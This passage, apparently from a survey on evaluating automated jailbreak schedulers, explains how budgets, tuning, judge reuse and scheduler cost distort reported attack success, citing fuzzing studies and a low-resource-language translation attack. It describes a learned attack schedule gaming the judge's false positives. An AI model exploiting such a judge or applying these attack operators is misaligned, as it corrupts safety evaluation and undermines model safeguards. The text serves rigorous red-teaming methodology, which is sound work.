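Success counts alone can be badly misleading. In one program, Klees and colleagues found 57,142 crashing inputs that AFL counted as unique, yet nine repairs fixed all of them. AFLFast found many more of these "unique" crashes than AFL, but was only slightly more likely to find more bugs in a given run.

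The leader can also change during a search. With one set of starting files, AFLFast led AFL by a median of four crashes to none after six hours, but AFL led by 14 to 8 after 24 hours. Both differences were statistically significant. A plot of successes and clusters against money spent shows such reversals and lets readers find the result for their own budget.

### Faults to look for in published tables

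| Fault | How it shows |
|---|---|
| Unequal budgets | Attempts, tokens or practice queries differ between rows, or the table omits them |
| Tuning on the test behaviours | The paper describes only one set of behaviours and doesn't explain how it chose its settings |
| One run per arm | There is no interval or spread, and removing two parts does less harm than removing one |
| Training judge reused as the measure | The same judge supplies the rewards and the final success rates |
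| Scheduler cost left out | The table counts only queries to the target |

AgentGA shows how much an unequal budget can matter. The full program ranked higher than a single long-running agent in 12 of 16 competitions, but it ran 4.7 times as many experiments and its language-model calls cost 20.7 times as much. Tan and colleagues also compared the two at equal budgets, using the programs' internal scores in the 13 competitions where these were comparable. With the same number of experiments, AgentGA did better in three and worse in eight. With the same number of tokens, it did better in one and worse in 12. They conclude that AgentGA's advantage comes from continuing the search longer.

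An unfair budget is harder to spot when one method does uncounted work beforehand. Schloegel and colleagues found unequal resources in eight fuzzing papers, four of which let the new fuzzer do preparatory work before its time began to count. A practice phase gives a learned scheduler the same unfair advantage if random choice gets no extra queries.

Tuning on the test behaviours favours the learned schedule over random choice, which has no settings to tune. If 20 equally good settings each break 60% of 100 behaviours on average, and their results vary independently, the best will score about 69% by luck. The excess is smaller when all 20 are tested on the same behaviours, but it doesn't disappear.

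Evaluating the scheduler with the same judge that trained it can produce an apparent gain where none exists, because the learned schedule may favor operators that trigger the judge's false positives. Suppose random choice and the learned schedule both truly succeed in 3% of attempts, and the judge catches 90% of successes. If it wrongly flags 2% of harmless responses under random choice and 6% under the learned schedule, the measured success rates are 4.6% and 8.5%.

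Nguyen and colleagues report an extreme case of a judge counting an operator's failures as successes. Translation into less common languages succeeded on 96.0% of requests according to a judge that looked for refusal phrases, but on only 2.7% according to a language model that assessed the content. In 31 of the 50 Vicuna responses they reviewed, the model had merely translated the request back into English. A second judge that supplies no rewards is a useful check, as long as it doesn't make the same mistakes as the first. In the example with rates of 4.6% and 8.5%, a person who read 100 flagged responses from each arm would find about 58 real successes under random choice and 32 under the learned schedule.

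Scheduler cost matters most when the scheduler calls a language model. If each query costs 11 cents and the scheduler adds 2 cents, the learned schedule must succeed about 18% more often per attempt than random choice to get as many successes on the same budget.
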